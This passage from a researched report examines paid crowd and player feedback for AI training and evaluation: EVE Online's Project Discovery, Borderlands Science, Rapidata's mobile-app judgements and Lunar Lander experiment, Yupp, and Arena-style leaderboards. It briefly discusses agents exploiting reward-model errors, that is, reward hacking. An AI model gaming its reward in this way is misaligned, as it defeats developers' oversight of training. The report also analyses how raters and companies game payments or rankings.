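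Tran's *EVE Online Gamers Tackle Flow Cytometry Data in Space* reports that more than 900,000 players have contributed to this phase since 2020. For a doctoral project at the University of British Columbia, Sebastiano Montante used their polygons to train flowMagic, a program that finds the clusters automatically (Montante, in *Machine learning algorithms in flow cytometry data analysis*). The players' judgements therefore train an AI system as examples of correct answers to copy, rather than as a reward.

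The pay has barely changed in ten years, with a maximum of 99,000 ISK at 99% accuracy. According to EVE University, players also get a crate of ship decorations at each new rank, and in 2021 a few players found PLEX in theirs, an item that CCP also sells for real money. The incentive to be careful may have weakened. One player complained in the forum thread *Thoughts on project discovery?* that careless work had consequences in the exoplanet phase but no longer did. However, Andrea Cossarizza, an immunologist working with the project, said in 2020 that the players' accuracy was very high.

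EVE Online's *The First Decade of Project Discovery* (2026) reports nearly a billion classifications by over 1.9 million participants, totaling 471 years of analysis, which works out to about 15 seconds per classification. Nearly 29,000 people had taken part in all three areas of research. A studio can reach crowds this large, and a small share of the participants stay for years.

### Borderlands Science

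EVE's players already liked science fiction and spreadsheets, so they may have been unusually willing to take part. In April 2020, MMOS tried a less obvious audience with Borderlands Science, a free addition to Borderlands 3. The game is a comic shooter from a series that has sold over 77 million copies. Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024), in *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*, report that over 4 million players solved more than 135 million puzzles.

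Players helped align about a million fragments of genetic sequence from bacteria in the human gut. As bacteria evolve, their sequences gain and lose letters, so biologists insert gaps to line up the corresponding letters again. They can then work out which bacteria are closely related. Programs align sequences quickly but make mistakes, and the players' job was to find better places for the gaps.

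In the game, each sequence is a stack of 4 to 10 coloured bricks, with 7 to 20 stacks side by side. Symbols on the left show the most common letter for each row in the existing alignment. The player pushes bricks upwards by inserting a limited number of yellow gap bricks, and scores points for bricks that match the symbols, with a bonus for a complete row. Before anyone plays, a simple greedy program, which takes whatever move looks best at the time, attempts the puzzle. Its result determines how many gap bricks the player may use and what score the player must beat to reach the next puzzle.

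Unlike both of EVE's payment rules, this one gave players in-game rewards for reaching a target score, regardless of what other people did or whether anyone knew the right answer. Players couldn't reach the target by clicking at random or copying the popular choice. But once they reached it, they had little reason to look for a better solution. The score was also an imperfect measure of alignment quality, because it rewarded agreement with the most common letters in an alignment that the researchers already suspected contained errors.

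The researchers dealt with this after paying players. They collected about 43 solutions per puzzle, measured how far each was from the best score and from the typical solution, and discarded about two-thirds of them. They treated the rest as votes on where the gaps should go. Consensus affected which solutions the researchers used but not what a player earned, so it gave players no reason to try to match each other's solutions.

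Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues attribute the turnout to putting the game's design first. Designers made a puzzle that suited a fast, noisy shooting game, and the scientists then fitted their problem to it. The puzzle stood on an arcade machine in the laboratory of one of the game's characters, who presented it with jokes. About 90% of players who visited the machine finished a ten-minute tutorial and at least one real puzzle. The equivalent figure for Phylo, an earlier alignment game from the same research group at McGill University, was about 10%. The median player solved 12 puzzles in Borderlands 3 and two in Phylo.

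Making the task more fun also made each answer less informative. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, whereas Borderlands Science had to combine millions. Unlike Phylo, Borderlands Science did not depend heavily on a few experts. Removing the work of the most active 10% of players lowered the evaluation measures by only 14% compared with removing the same amount of data at random.

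The family tree of bacteria derived from the players' alignment was closer to a reference tree than those from standard programs. On a combined measure of distance, where lower is better, the players' tree scored 48.4, the greedy program's 65.0 and the others between 66.4 and 87.2. The players therefore improved on the greedy program, which had set their targets. But the team had used measures of this kind to tune how it combined the votes, which favours its method. The result was closer to a draw on a more independent test, which measured how well a tree separates groups of people by health and habits, such as how often they brush their teeth. The players' tree reached a higher level of statistical significance than the reference on 13 variables and a lower one on 10.

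The group has since used the solutions in work with agents. In one study, reinforcement learning agents learned the players' strategies for these puzzles. In another, an agent trained with human solutions did better than one trained without them. The players supplied demonstrations, because they solved the puzzles themselves and never saw an agent's attempt.

### From labelling data to rewarding an agent

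To turn Project Discovery into a source of reward, a studio would need to replace the cell images with recordings of what an agent did. Players would then compare or mark the recordings, as the hired raters did for Atari and the Playhouse. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, so 33 million judgements would cover 500 such games even if 12 players judged every pair.

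Timing would be a larger problem. The Protein Atlas had a fixed collection of images, so players could classify them at any time. But an agent changes as it learns, so the developer would need players to return for every round, even after the novelty had worn off. Project Discovery's payments fell by 78% between March and August 2016. They recovered to 171 billion ISK that December, after EVE introduced free accounts and gained new players who found the pay attractive.

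The test images would also have to change. Biologists can establish which part of a cell contains a protein, but often nobody can establish which of two strategies is better. A developer could use clear cases, such as a ship that delivers its cargo and one that loses it on the way, but EVE's players learned to spot tests like that. The tests would also go out of date, because clips of a clumsy early agent would be easy to tell apart from the latest recordings.

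Players who disagree with the majority are also less likely to be wrong when the question is about preference. If nine of twelve players see mitochondria in an image and three see something else, the three are probably wrong. But if nine prefer an aggressive companion and three prefer a cautious one, all twelve may be reporting their preferences correctly, and a filter that removes unusual answers would discard the minority's preferences.

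EVE players had no stake in how a cell was labelled, apart from their pay. But they compete for territory and trade with one another, and an agent trained on their votes might later join in. A player who earns a living from mining might mark down an agent that mines well. An alliance with thousands of members might vote together for behaviour that suited it. Test images would not reveal this, because such players would answer them correctly and vote strategically only on other items.

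### Google DeepMind and the studio behind EVE

In May 2026, Google DeepMind took a minority stake in CCP Games, which renamed itself Fenris Creations. The studio was then buying itself back from its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, for $120 million, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. The size of DeepMind's investment is undisclosed, but Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* reports that the studio's chief executive, Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, put it "in the millions" of dollars. IceNews' *Google DeepMind invests in Icelandic gaming studio for AI research* (2026) says the investment enabled the buy-back, although an investment in the millions may have covered only part of the price.

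In August, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) set out DeepMind's plans in *From Atari to EVE Online*. The research begins on an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players. DeepMind wants to study how agents plan over weeks or months, remember what has happened, and learn new skills without forgetting old ones. The next stage is EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world. There, the researchers want to see how people and agents coexist. DeepMind would wait until the agents' abilities are mature before considering bringing them into the live EVE Online or EVE Vanguard, a shooting game set in the same universe.

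Engadget and IceNews both wrote that DeepMind would study player behaviour on isolated servers, and Engadget asked whether players would get anything in return for having researchers track and catalogue their actions. DeepMind's own description is somewhat different, more specific and probably the better guide. According to that description, no live players take part in the first stage, so there is nobody in the game to pay for feedback.

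None of these accounts mentions paying players to judge an agent at any later stage either. The money went to the company in exchange for shares. Players have already contributed to Aura Guidance, a feature the partners built that uses Google's Gemini models to help new pilots. It draws on real questions and answers from the game's Rookie Help channel. Players wrote those answers for one another, and Moufarek and Bolton describe no payment for them.

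EVE Frontier would be the natural place to try paid feedback, because players there would meet the agents and could report how they behaved. The studio has ten years of experience running such a scheme, but it would need developers to build and maintain a new one. Yadaryon Vondawn was already worried by October 2016 that CCP would spend its development time elsewhere and leave Project Discovery's known flaws unfixed. In November 2026, Kaser (2026) reported in *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* that Fenris had laid off some of its development staff.

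## Judging tasks inside mobile apps

CCP's developers had to work on Project Discovery, but the publisher of a mobile game can get judging tasks from a broker, a company that places them in many apps. The tasks often replace a reward ad, which a player chooses to watch in return for coins or an extra life. The AI developer pays the broker for answers, and the broker pays the publisher for the space. The player answers a short question to earn the coins or skip the ad, but receives no cash.

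Rapidata, a broker founded in Zurich, shows developers' questions to people playing games on their phones, who can answer instead of watching an advertisement. One example in its documentation asks which of two generated pictures better matches "a small blue book sitting on a large red book". The developer uploads the pictures and requests ten answers, which is the default. Rapidata translates the question into the language of each player's phone, and the player taps one of the pictures and goes back to the game. Prices start at $4 per 1,000 responses, so ten answers cost as little as four cents.

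It is unclear how much of this reaches the publisher, but the publisher would want at least what the advertisement would have earned. Zhou (2024), in *GameLabel-10K*, measured that amount by replacing reward ads with picture comparisons in Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game. Players judged over 16,000 pairs, five at a time, and the game lost about $8 in advertising revenue, or a quarter of a cent for each set of five. Five answers from Rapidata would cost a developer two cents, eight times as much, which would leave something for both the broker and the publisher. But advertising rates vary between games, and a publisher could lose money if players who earn free currency buy less of it. Zhou tried to measure that loss, but the game's monthly revenue fluctuated too much.

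### StageZero

Thomas and Nicklas Forss founded StageZero in Helsinki in 2016 to use AI in games. They found that training data was scarce and expensive, and decided to get it from players. In January 2022, VentureBeat reported that the company had 11 people and had raised $1.8 million. In its "microtasks", players earned coins and extra lives for drawing boxes around objects in pictures or speaking short translations. They produced examples for vision and speech systems but did not judge what an AI system had done. StageZero claimed that its own benchmarks showed higher accuracy than Amazon Mechanical Turk at a third of the cost.

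StartupIntros' *StageZero Technologies*, an undated directory entry, describes the company as a language-data platform for conversational AI that still uses microtasks in mobile games. This suggests the company came to concentrate on language, but a directory entry is weak evidence, and we don't know whether StageZero still operates.

### Rapidata's crowd and its trust scores

Rapidata sells human judgements of AI output. According to VentureBeat, it reaches people through apps such as Candy Crush and Duolingo, where users can choose a feedback task instead of a video advertisement. Its founder, Jason Corkill, says that 50% to 60% of users choose the task, though they may do so more because they dislike advertisements than because they care about the task. As a student working on robotics and computer vision, Corkill was frustrated by waiting weeks for people to label data. The company announced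 $8.5 million in funding in February 2026.

The company gives inconsistent figures for its size. It told VentureBeat that it reached 15 to 20 million people and could process 1.5 million judgements in an hour. Its website claims 32 million people in one answer and 10 million in another, and gives a rate of over 300,000 responses an hour. Some of these may be peak figures. *Finding the Subjective Truth*, by two of its employees, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), gives a firmer count. It reports over 2 million votes on pictures, collected within a few days from 144,292 people in 145 countries, or about 14 votes per person.

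The interface was designed for people in a hurry. A session had up to three comparisons and took 12.5 seconds on average. When players were asked which picture matched a caption, the caption appeared word by word, and they had to tap "Done" before choosing. Anyone who answered too quickly had to wait five seconds. Some pairs were golden questions, which had an obvious right answer.

Rapidata recognises returning users by an anonymous ID, without collecting names, and gives each a trust score between 0 and 1. Rapidata's *Interpreting the Results* explains that the score depends on the user's answers to golden questions and the difficulty of those questions. When users choose between two pictures, the picture whose voters have the higher total score wins. If two people with scores of 0.4 choose picture A and one person with a score of 0.85 chooses picture B, B wins by 0.85 to 0.80.

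Customers also receive each rater's age group, gender and occupation, but these details may be unreliable. Age and gender are self-reported, and one person in the guide's sample results is listed as under 18 and working in healthcare. Two of the three people in that sample are listed as under 18, so rules that protect children may apply.

In its own test, Rapidata compared its crowd with Prolific, a site that pays research participants by the hour, on 300 questions with known answers. Single answers were right 91.6% of the time from Rapidata and 98.0% of the time from Prolific. But 1,000 answers cost $4 from Rapidata and $76 from Prolific, so a buyer can make up for Rapidata's lower accuracy by collecting more answers and taking a majority vote. The majority was right on every question with 23 responses per question from Rapidata, or seven from Prolific. For 1,000 questions, that would cost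 $92 from Rapidata and $532 from Prolific. The result applies only to questions that have a right answer.

Outside researchers have also used these raters. According to Rapidata's *Setting the Standard for Model Evaluation*, a paper on the image generator Lumina-Image 2.0 was the first independent academic work to feature the company. But using a crowd's votes to evaluate a model doesn't test whether the crowd was careful. Zhou's experiment tested this with a different crowd and only one game.

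### Players who only want the coins

Zhou's 188 players were ordinary users of Armchair Commander. About 6,000 of the pairs they judged were golden questions, in which one picture came from the prompt on the screen and the other from an entirely different prompt. These should have been easy, but the average player got only 74% right, and random tapping would get 50%. A player who paid attention 48% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would get the same score.

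Zhou paid players according to their accuracy on the golden questions. Players who did badly permanently lost access to the task and had to watch advertisements again. This raised the average accuracy behind each label to 83%, which is equivalent to being attentive about two-thirds of the time. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the prompt closely. The game briefly allowed ties, which players could choose without looking, like "cytoplasm" in EVE Online. Some chose a tie by default, even when one picture was clearly better.

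Sixteen players supplied nearly half of the labels, and one of them judged over 2,000 pairs. Labels collected this way could therefore mainly reflect the tastes of a few people who especially wanted the currency, even if the game had a large audience.

The labels still seemed to be useful. Zhou trained an image generator, Flux Schnell, on the pictures players preferred, and found that it followed prompts better. The paper supports this with example pictures rather than a score. Picture quality fell, but by a similar amount when Zhou trained the generator on its own pictures without the players' choices, so the labels were probably not the cause.

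Someone who takes a task to avoid an advertisement has a reason to finish quickly, although Rapidata argues that voluntary participation reduces bias from incentives. The five-second penalty removes the reward for rushing, because a player who taps instantly through three comparisons has to wait 15 seconds, which is longer than the average session. But a player can avoid the penalty by waiting for the minimum time and then tapping either picture, so only the golden questions and the trust score give players a reason to look at the pictures.

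### Teaching an agent to land

Rapidata's *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which this kind of crowd supplied the reward for an agent. The agent controlled a small spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad between two flags, on terrain that changes every time. Rapidata didn't use the environment's built-in reward, which penalises states less likely to lead to a good landing, such as high speed or a steep tilt.

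The company followed the method of Christiano and colleagues, with app users instead of contractors. Each user saw two short clips of the agent trying to land and chose the one in which the craft seemed more likely to come down slowly on its legs without tilting. According to the instructions, the craft should ideally also land between the flags and stop.

Rapidata wrote seven example pairs to teach users the task and test them. It published settings that it describes as very similar to the ones it used. Under the published settings, users with a score below 0.6 judged three example pairs before getting two real ones, those with a score from 0.6 up to 0.75 judged two, and those with a score of 0.75 or higher judged one. Even for the most trusted users, a third of answers were therefore tests, and anyone who returned often would probably have seen all seven example pairs.

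Training began with 500 comparisons, which Rapidata used to fit the first reward model. The agent then trained against that model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After every 500,000 steps, the company collected another 200 comparisons. Over 10 million steps, this came to

500 + 19 × 200 = 4,300 comparisons

The 4,300 comparisons are fewer than the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game, but far more than the 700 that were enough for their simulated robots. At Rapidata's current starting price, collecting all 4,300 would cost about $17 with one paid response each, or $172 with ten.

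Rapidata reports that, by the end, the agent consistently landed slowly. The company also examined the reward model and found that it gave a higher reward for firing the main engine when the craft was falling close to the ground, which prevents a crash. When the craft was drifting down to the right, the model gave a higher reward for firing the left engine than the right one, which counteracts the push at the start.

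The reward for using the main engine near the ground grew during the second half of training, and the agent became more cautious. The built-in reward discourages use of the main engine, so Rapidata thinks it would have produced behaviour closer to the agent's three-quarters of the way through training. The company attributes the difference to the word "slowly" in its question, which did not ask raters to consider fuel. Comparing clips in pairs may also have contributed. When both clips show a safe landing, a rater who follows the instruction still prefers the slower one, so training may keep making the agent slower after it has learned to land safely.

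This is decent evidence that a crowd of app users can supply a usable reward for a simple task, but Rapidata left out some obvious comparisons. It didn't train a second agent on the built-in reward, so its account of how that agent would have behaved is a guess. Without a test using contractors, we can't tell whether they would have produced the same agent with fewer comparisons or a worse one even with more. Rapidata also gave no success rate, number of raters or total cost. It's unclear how much the crowd added to the developer's own description of a good landing, because the question stated the criteria and the example pairs selected users who applied them as Rapidata intended.

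### Asking people while the model trains

In the Lunar Lander experiment, a reward model scored the agent between batches of human judgements. Rapidata's *Replace the reward model with real humans* proposes having people provide the scores directly. A good reason to want fresh judgements is the common assumption, described in RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the best preference data comes from the model currently in training. Results from the Pong agents trained on old comparisons support this assumption.

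Rapidata's *Online RLHF* describes how one training step would work for an image generator. The generator produces eight pictures from one prompt, which make 28 possible pairs. Software chooses the pairs likely to be most informative and sends them to app users. The software then turns their votes into a ranking, and the generator trains on it. The developer sets a time limit, after which training continues with whatever votes have arrived.

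The company's illustration suggests that speed would be a problem. It shows 323 sets of pictures open at once, a crowd giving 6,320 votes a minute, and a target of 500 votes for each set. With the five-minute limit in the sample code, each set would get about 98 votes. Rapidata says a step can take three to eight seconds from start to finish. In that time, the same crowd could give each set fewer than three votes, very few for ranking eight pictures.

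An agent that acts many times would need even more votes. At the same rate, one vote on each of the lander's 10 million steps would take about 26 hours and cost $40,000. A reward model trained on 4,300 comparisons scored those steps for far less. The company also suggests training a reward model on the live votes, which may be more practical. Corkill told VentureBeat that a few clients already request human judgements from inside the training process, but he didn't name them or describe their results.

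Rapidata advertises people as "a reward you can't hack". Removing the reward model stops an agent from exploiting that model's errors, but people can make errors too. If they have four seconds to judge a picture, training will favour pictures that look good in that time, even if they have flaws that take longer to notice.

### Tasks that fit into a few seconds

Mobile apps are best suited to questions that most people can answer at a glance, such as whether a voice sounds natural or a hand has too many fingers. For these, a large and varied crowd may be more useful than a small team of specialists, but the questions may have to change as models improve. In October 2026, Rapidata's *Research* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,100 pictures in which visible glitches no longer showed that a picture came from one of the best image generators, though people could still tell which pictures were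 made by AI. Questions about glitches would therefore be less useful for judging those generators.

Small screens limit what people can judge. Zhou tried showing four pictures at once, but players had trouble seeing details such as warped hands. They also struggled with prompts that named obscure celebrities, historical figures or art styles. Rapidata limits the text that accompanies a task to 400 characters, and its software can shorten longer text to the part that seems relevant. The company says its service isn't built for hour-long surveys or for work that needs qualified specialists, such as medical or legal review.

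Short judging tasks in mobile apps favour agent behaviour whose quality is visible in a short clip. A viewer can see immediately that a spacecraft is about to crash. A five-minute Playhouse episode lasts as long as 24 average Rapidata sessions, and a viewer who sees only a few seconds may not know what the agent was asked to do. A developer could cut long recordings into clips, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips had confused their raters in Qbert. An hour of an agent's spreadsheet work would be even harder to judge, because a mistake in one cell may matter only when someone uses the result.

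## Yupp: credits for choosing between chatbot answers

Yupp, a website that opened in June 2025, paid people to compare chatbots' answers to questions they had typed themselves. An answer may run to several paragraphs, while a player waiting for coins can judge a picture in a few seconds. But Yupp's users had some reason to read the answers, because they had asked the questions. They earned credits, which they could spend on more questions or exchange for cash.

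Yupp's founders were Pankaj Gupta, who had run consumer engineering at Google Pay and Coinbase, and Gilad Mishne, a former machine learning lead at Google X. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, led the $33 million seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). The other investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. Both worked at companies that might have wanted the data.

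Yupp planned to give users free access to models and sell their judgements to AI companies. a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* describes each choice as a digitally signed "packet" of preference data that developers could use to evaluate or further train a model. a16z crypto also expected old data to "expire" as newer judgements replaced it, so customers would always want more. The Pong and Playhouse experiments give this some support, but only developers who are still training on ordinary users' preferences need new ones.

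### From prompt to scratch card

Users signed in with a Google account and typed a prompt. A text prompt cost 50 credits and a picture cost 100, according to PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review*. Two models answered side by side. The user chose the better answer and gave reasons, either in their own words or by picking labels. Bankless' *Yupp* gives "better style" and "faster" as examples of these labels. A digital scratch card then revealed a payment, usually between 0 and 250 credits.

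The reasons for a choice could help a buyer interpret it. If someone preferred an answer because it arrived sooner, the choice is not evidence that the answer was better written. A reward model's input is normally only the text, so a developer who ignored the reasons would train it to score the faster model's writing higher.

SiliconANGLE reported when Yupp launched that better feedback would earn more credits. In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a reviewer noticed that she earned more when she ticked more feedback options, but the payments were so random that it was hard to be sure how they were set. If she was right, users had a reason to tick options that didn't apply.

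Yupp would have had difficulty checking users' feedback the way Project Discovery did, because it had no answer key for a question that a user had just made up. It could have tested users' attention by occasionally replacing one of the two chatbot answers with an obviously bad one, but this would have spoiled the service for people who wanted a second opinion.

### What a judgement paid

Yupp valued 1,000 credits at $1 and limited cash payments to $10 a day and $50 a month, so the monthly limit was 50,000 credits. At the usual maximum of 250 credits (25 cents) a card, reaching that limit took at least

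50,000 / 250 = 200 judgements

This ignores the price of the prompts. Later in 2025, a reviewer for Make Tech Easier paid about 100 credits for a private chat and about 50 for a follow-up question, with half-price chats for users who let others read them. The number of judgements needed therefore depended on both the average card and the type of prompt:

| Average card | Judgements needed if each prompt costs 50 credits | Judgements needed if each prompt costs 100 credits |
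|---|---|---|
| 250 credits | 250 | 334 |
| 150 credits | 500 | 1,000 |
| 125 credits | 667 | 2,000 |

The same reviewer typically earned back more than the prompts cost, so for that person the average card probably paid more than the average prompt cost. Tom's Guide estimated earnings of roughly $1 to $5 an hour.

A user's first payment could come much sooner. PaidFromSurveys received 5,000 credits for joining and needed 6,000 to withdraw money. A lucky user who gained 200 credits per judgement on 50-credit prompts could reach that threshold after five judgements. Yupp would then have paid $6, or $1.20 per judgement. The joining bonus probably explains how the Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour, a much higher rate than her own hourly estimate.

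A reviewer for PaidFromSurveys found one payment method that paid less than the advertised exchange rate, giving only $0.20 for 1,000 credits. When the reviewer had enough credits to withdraw, Yupp listed the payment option as temporarily unavailable and gave no reason.

Yupp probably needed some restriction of this kind, because the scheme could only work if most people withdrew little or nothing. Yupp eventually had 1.3 million users, and if each had withdrawn $50 in the same month, the company would have owed them $65 million, nearly twice its seed funding.

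Even so, 25 cents is about 60 times Rapidata's starting price of 0.4 cents per response. The products differ, since a Yupp user supplied a prompt, read two full answers and explained the choice. Yupp paid no cash when a user spent the credits on more prompts, but it then had to provide two more answers for each one, whereas Rapidata's customers supply the material for people to judge.

### Second accounts and careless votes

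Besides the dollar limits, Yupp allowed one withdrawal a day, three a week and six a month. With these limits, a person or program that clicks all day on one account still earns no more than $50 a month. The limits do much less to stop someone with several accounts. Make Tech Easier suggested that readers set up a separate Google account if they didn't want to use their main one, which was reasonable advice about privacy but also shows how easily one person could appear to be two users.

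Creating accounts could pay better than judging answers. PaidFromSurveys describes a referral scheme that gave the inviter 5,000 credits and the newcomer 2,500 once the newcomer had typed a prompt and given feedback. Someone who invited themselves with a second account would collect 7,500 credits for one judgement, as much as from 30 of the best scratch cards. Yupp did not offer referrals to every user, possibly because it feared this kind of abuse.

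*The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), which a pseudonymous writer posted the day after the launch, recommended inviting real friends or "well-maintained secondary accounts". It also suggested making small, regular withdrawals within the limits, because forcing the volume would look artificial. The guide is evidence that some users intended to run multiple accounts from the start, but it doesn't show how many did or how many of them Yupp caught, so we don't know how many people the 1.3 million accounts represented.

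The guide also supplied sample comments, including one that praised a model for "greater factual accuracy". A user could paste that under any answer without checking any facts. If Yupp scored feedback by how detailed and specific it looked, it would have paid more for that comment than for an honest "I liked the second one". The guide's advice to always pick a winner would have hidden cases where users saw no difference between the answers.

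Random payments may have made this sort of gaming harder to learn. Suppose each card is equally likely to pay any amount from 0 to 250 credits, and pasting a standard comment raises the average by 30. A user who tried answering with and without the comment would need roughly 90 cards to be reasonably confident that it helped. But an honest user would find it just as hard to discover that careful feedback paid more. In EVE Online, by contrast, players saw their accuracy rating fall after a mistake and knew that a lower rating would reduce their pay.

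According to a16z crypto, "no one can manipulate the rewards or results", because Yupp would use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards. The record can prove that a particular account made a particular choice, but not that the account's owner read the answers or that two accounts belong to different people. Bad data is more likely to come from people who don't read the answers or who use several accounts than from altered records.

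Payment also affected what people asked. Tom's Guide told readers that coding, image generation and logic puzzles tended to earn more, and Yupp suggested prompts to anyone who couldn't think of one. Someone who submits a logic puzzle to earn credits doesn't need the solution and has less reason to check it. Bankless praised Yupp for capturing genuine preferences from people using AI for their own purposes, instead of setting them artificial tasks. In cases like the logic puzzle, however, the buyer would still get an artificial task, and would find it hard to distinguish from a real one.

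### Why Yupp closed

Gupta announced on 31 March 2026 that Yupp would close, less than ten months after its launch. Users had until 15 April to download their chats, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. A longer version of that report, reposted by Infinity Compliance, quotes Gupta as writing that he had learned from earlier start-ups to acknowledge early what was not working, and that the company would return its remaining money to investors. Some of the team were moving to another AI company, which he didn't name.

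Several AI laboratories were paying Yupp, according to the report, which does not give their names or the amounts. The company still concluded that there was not enough demand for its main product. Gupta attributed this mainly to the rise of agents, which connect models to tools, memory and outside services.

This is plausible because Yupp's format suited answers that a user could read and compare. A user can read two chatbots' explanations of a tax rule and choose the clearer one. If two agents each prepare a tax return, the user has to check the figures in both and can file only one. Yupp would also have had to give two unfamiliar systems access to the user's documents. These difficulties do not mean that agents need less human judgement. The Playhouse raters successfully judged an agent's work after the researchers designed a new way to do it.

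*Paid to use AI*, Nico's analysis for the start-up newsletter Failory, adds that laboratories had moved much of their spending from consumer feedback to specialists (covered in the next section). It cites a TechCrunch report that laboratories increasingly relied on people with doctorates and other experts. This shift probably explains more than the rise of agents does. A typical user can tell which of two answers is easier to follow, but often can't tell which contains the correct proof or the safer contract clause, and paying them with scratch cards would not give them that knowledge.

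Nico also suspects that people grew tired of comparing answers, since most want one system that works. He points out that Yupp added a feature called "Help Me Choose". His figures are consistent with low activity. He reports that Yupp collected "millions" of preferences a month. If that means fewer than ten million, the average registered user gave fewer than eight a month. However, free websites usually have many inactive accounts, and a few million judgements a month would still have been far more than the Atari or Playhouse teams used.

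The cost of providing the models is harder to assess. Users paid for prompts with credits that Yupp had given them, so the cost of the answers had to be covered by investors, by customers for the data, or by AI companies that supplied their models cheaply. Make Tech Easier says that companies gave Yupp access to their models, but not on what terms. Yupp had not run out of money, since it still had some to return, but the running costs may have made it less attractive to wait for demand to improve.

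### Paying in tokens

Bankless called Yupp a "train-to-earn" project, meaning one that rewards people for helping to train AI, often in cryptocurrency. Yupp was a fairly conservative example because it gave its credits a stated dollar value and let users take payment through PayPal. A project that issues its own tradable token, by contrast, can pay contributors before it has sold any data, because the token's price depends on what traders will give for it. Contributors then carry the risk that no customer ever appears. A rise in the token's price could also attract many raters even if no developer wanted their judgements.

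The key question about such a project is therefore whether it has customers who pay for the data with outside money. Yupp reportedly had several, but without their names or the size of their contracts, its example is weak evidence that others could sell feedback the same way.

### Votes in return for free answers

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, also asks visitors to choose between two models' answers, and uses their votes to rank the models. It gives visitors free use of the models instead of cash, so they can't earn money by opening extra accounts or writing longer comments. But they receive the answers before they vote, so they lose nothing by voting carelessly, and anyone who wants a particular model to do well has a reason to vote for it.

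Most visitors seem to take reasonable care. *VisionArena* (2024) checks users' votes on conversations involving images against four doctoral students' judgements of 516 comparisons. The model ranking based on the students' judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with the one based on users' votes (1 would mean identical rankings). On 100 comparisons that three of the students all judged, users agreed with the students 72% of the time when ties were left out, while the students agreed with one another 77% of the time.

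Someone who clicks at random agrees with an expert half the time. The users' result is therefore about what we would expect if a fifth of them clicked at random and the rest agreed with experts as often as experts agree among themselves:

0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 50% = 71.6%

With only 100 comparisons, the difference could also be chance. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, so they may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with an expert. Zhou's players, who only wanted coins, seemed to pay attention about half the time.

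*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) showed that poor votes can make the rankings on an open leaderboard wrong even when they are only 10% of the total, whether the people casting them don't care or are cheating.

Cheating can change a ranking with fewer votes than random voting can. Suppose that honest voters prefer model A to model B by 52% to 48%. Evenly spread random votes would leave A ahead, but if a tenth of all votes come from people who always choose B, A's share falls to 46.8% and B takes the lead. Just under 4% would produce a tie. Random votes can still reorder models if some models receive more of them than others. Suppose two equally good models would each win 70% of honest votes against the same opponents. If a fifth of the votes in one model's matches are random, its share drops to 66% and it ranks below the other.

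In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing just 0.003% of all votes changed which model came first. According to *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, many of the influential votes looked like mistakes, with the user choosing the clearly worse answer. On another platform, which used expert raters and better prompts, the researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 evaluations, or about 3%, to change the top model.

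That comparison favours the experts, but the result partly depends on how close the leading models were on each platform. The researchers also saw all the votes before choosing the ones whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing the same number at random would very rarely have such an effect, and someone trying to rig the ranking would have to add votes without knowing how everyone else would vote.

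This fragility matters more for a leaderboard than for a reward model. When two models are almost tied, a few votes can decide which company can advertise first place, but a reward model fitted to the same votes would hardly change. Training is more vulnerable to biases that many voters share, such as a preference for longer answers.

Companies can also raise their ranking without casting votes. Bankless refers to reports that leading AI companies privately tested several versions of a model on the site before releasing one. This helps even when the versions are equally good, because each score contains some random error and the company can publish the highest. With five equally good versions, the highest score would on average be about 1.2 standard errors too high.

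LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected criticism of how the company ran its ranking. The company confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and said that the biggest laboratories often have several of these models. Free answers attract visitors only if the answers are good, so a site that offers them in return for feedback has a reason to show weak models less often. It will then collect more judgements about models that are already popular and fewer about those whose developers may need feedback most.

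The voters are also a self-selected group. *compar:IA*, the French government's equivalent of Arena, collects prompts and preferences in French and published its first ranking in November 2025. The project's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that its results depend on who uses the site and what they ask, and recommends treating positions as only a rough guide. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) object to producing a single ranking when people want different things. If 60% of voters write code and prefer model A, while 40% write letters and prefer model B, the ranking puts A first even though B is the better choice for the letter writers.

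Prolific argues that open voting sites probably attract too many people who are comfortable with technology. For its own ranking, HUMAINE, it recruited participants from different groups and weighted their answers to match census data. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in this argument, but the French project raises the same concern about itself. Prolific also required a conversation of at least three turns before each judgement, which would be harder to require of people who visit a site for free answers.

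## Professionals paid by the hour to grade AI work

AI laboratories turn to brokers for the expert judgement that Yupp's users could not supply. These brokers recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals as contractors, assign them to projects and charge the laboratory for their work. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the best known. Their contractors write difficult prompts, check a model's reasoning and grade its answers. Some also write rubrics, which a program can use to score an agent thousands of times after the expert has stopped work.

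### Rates, revenue and clients

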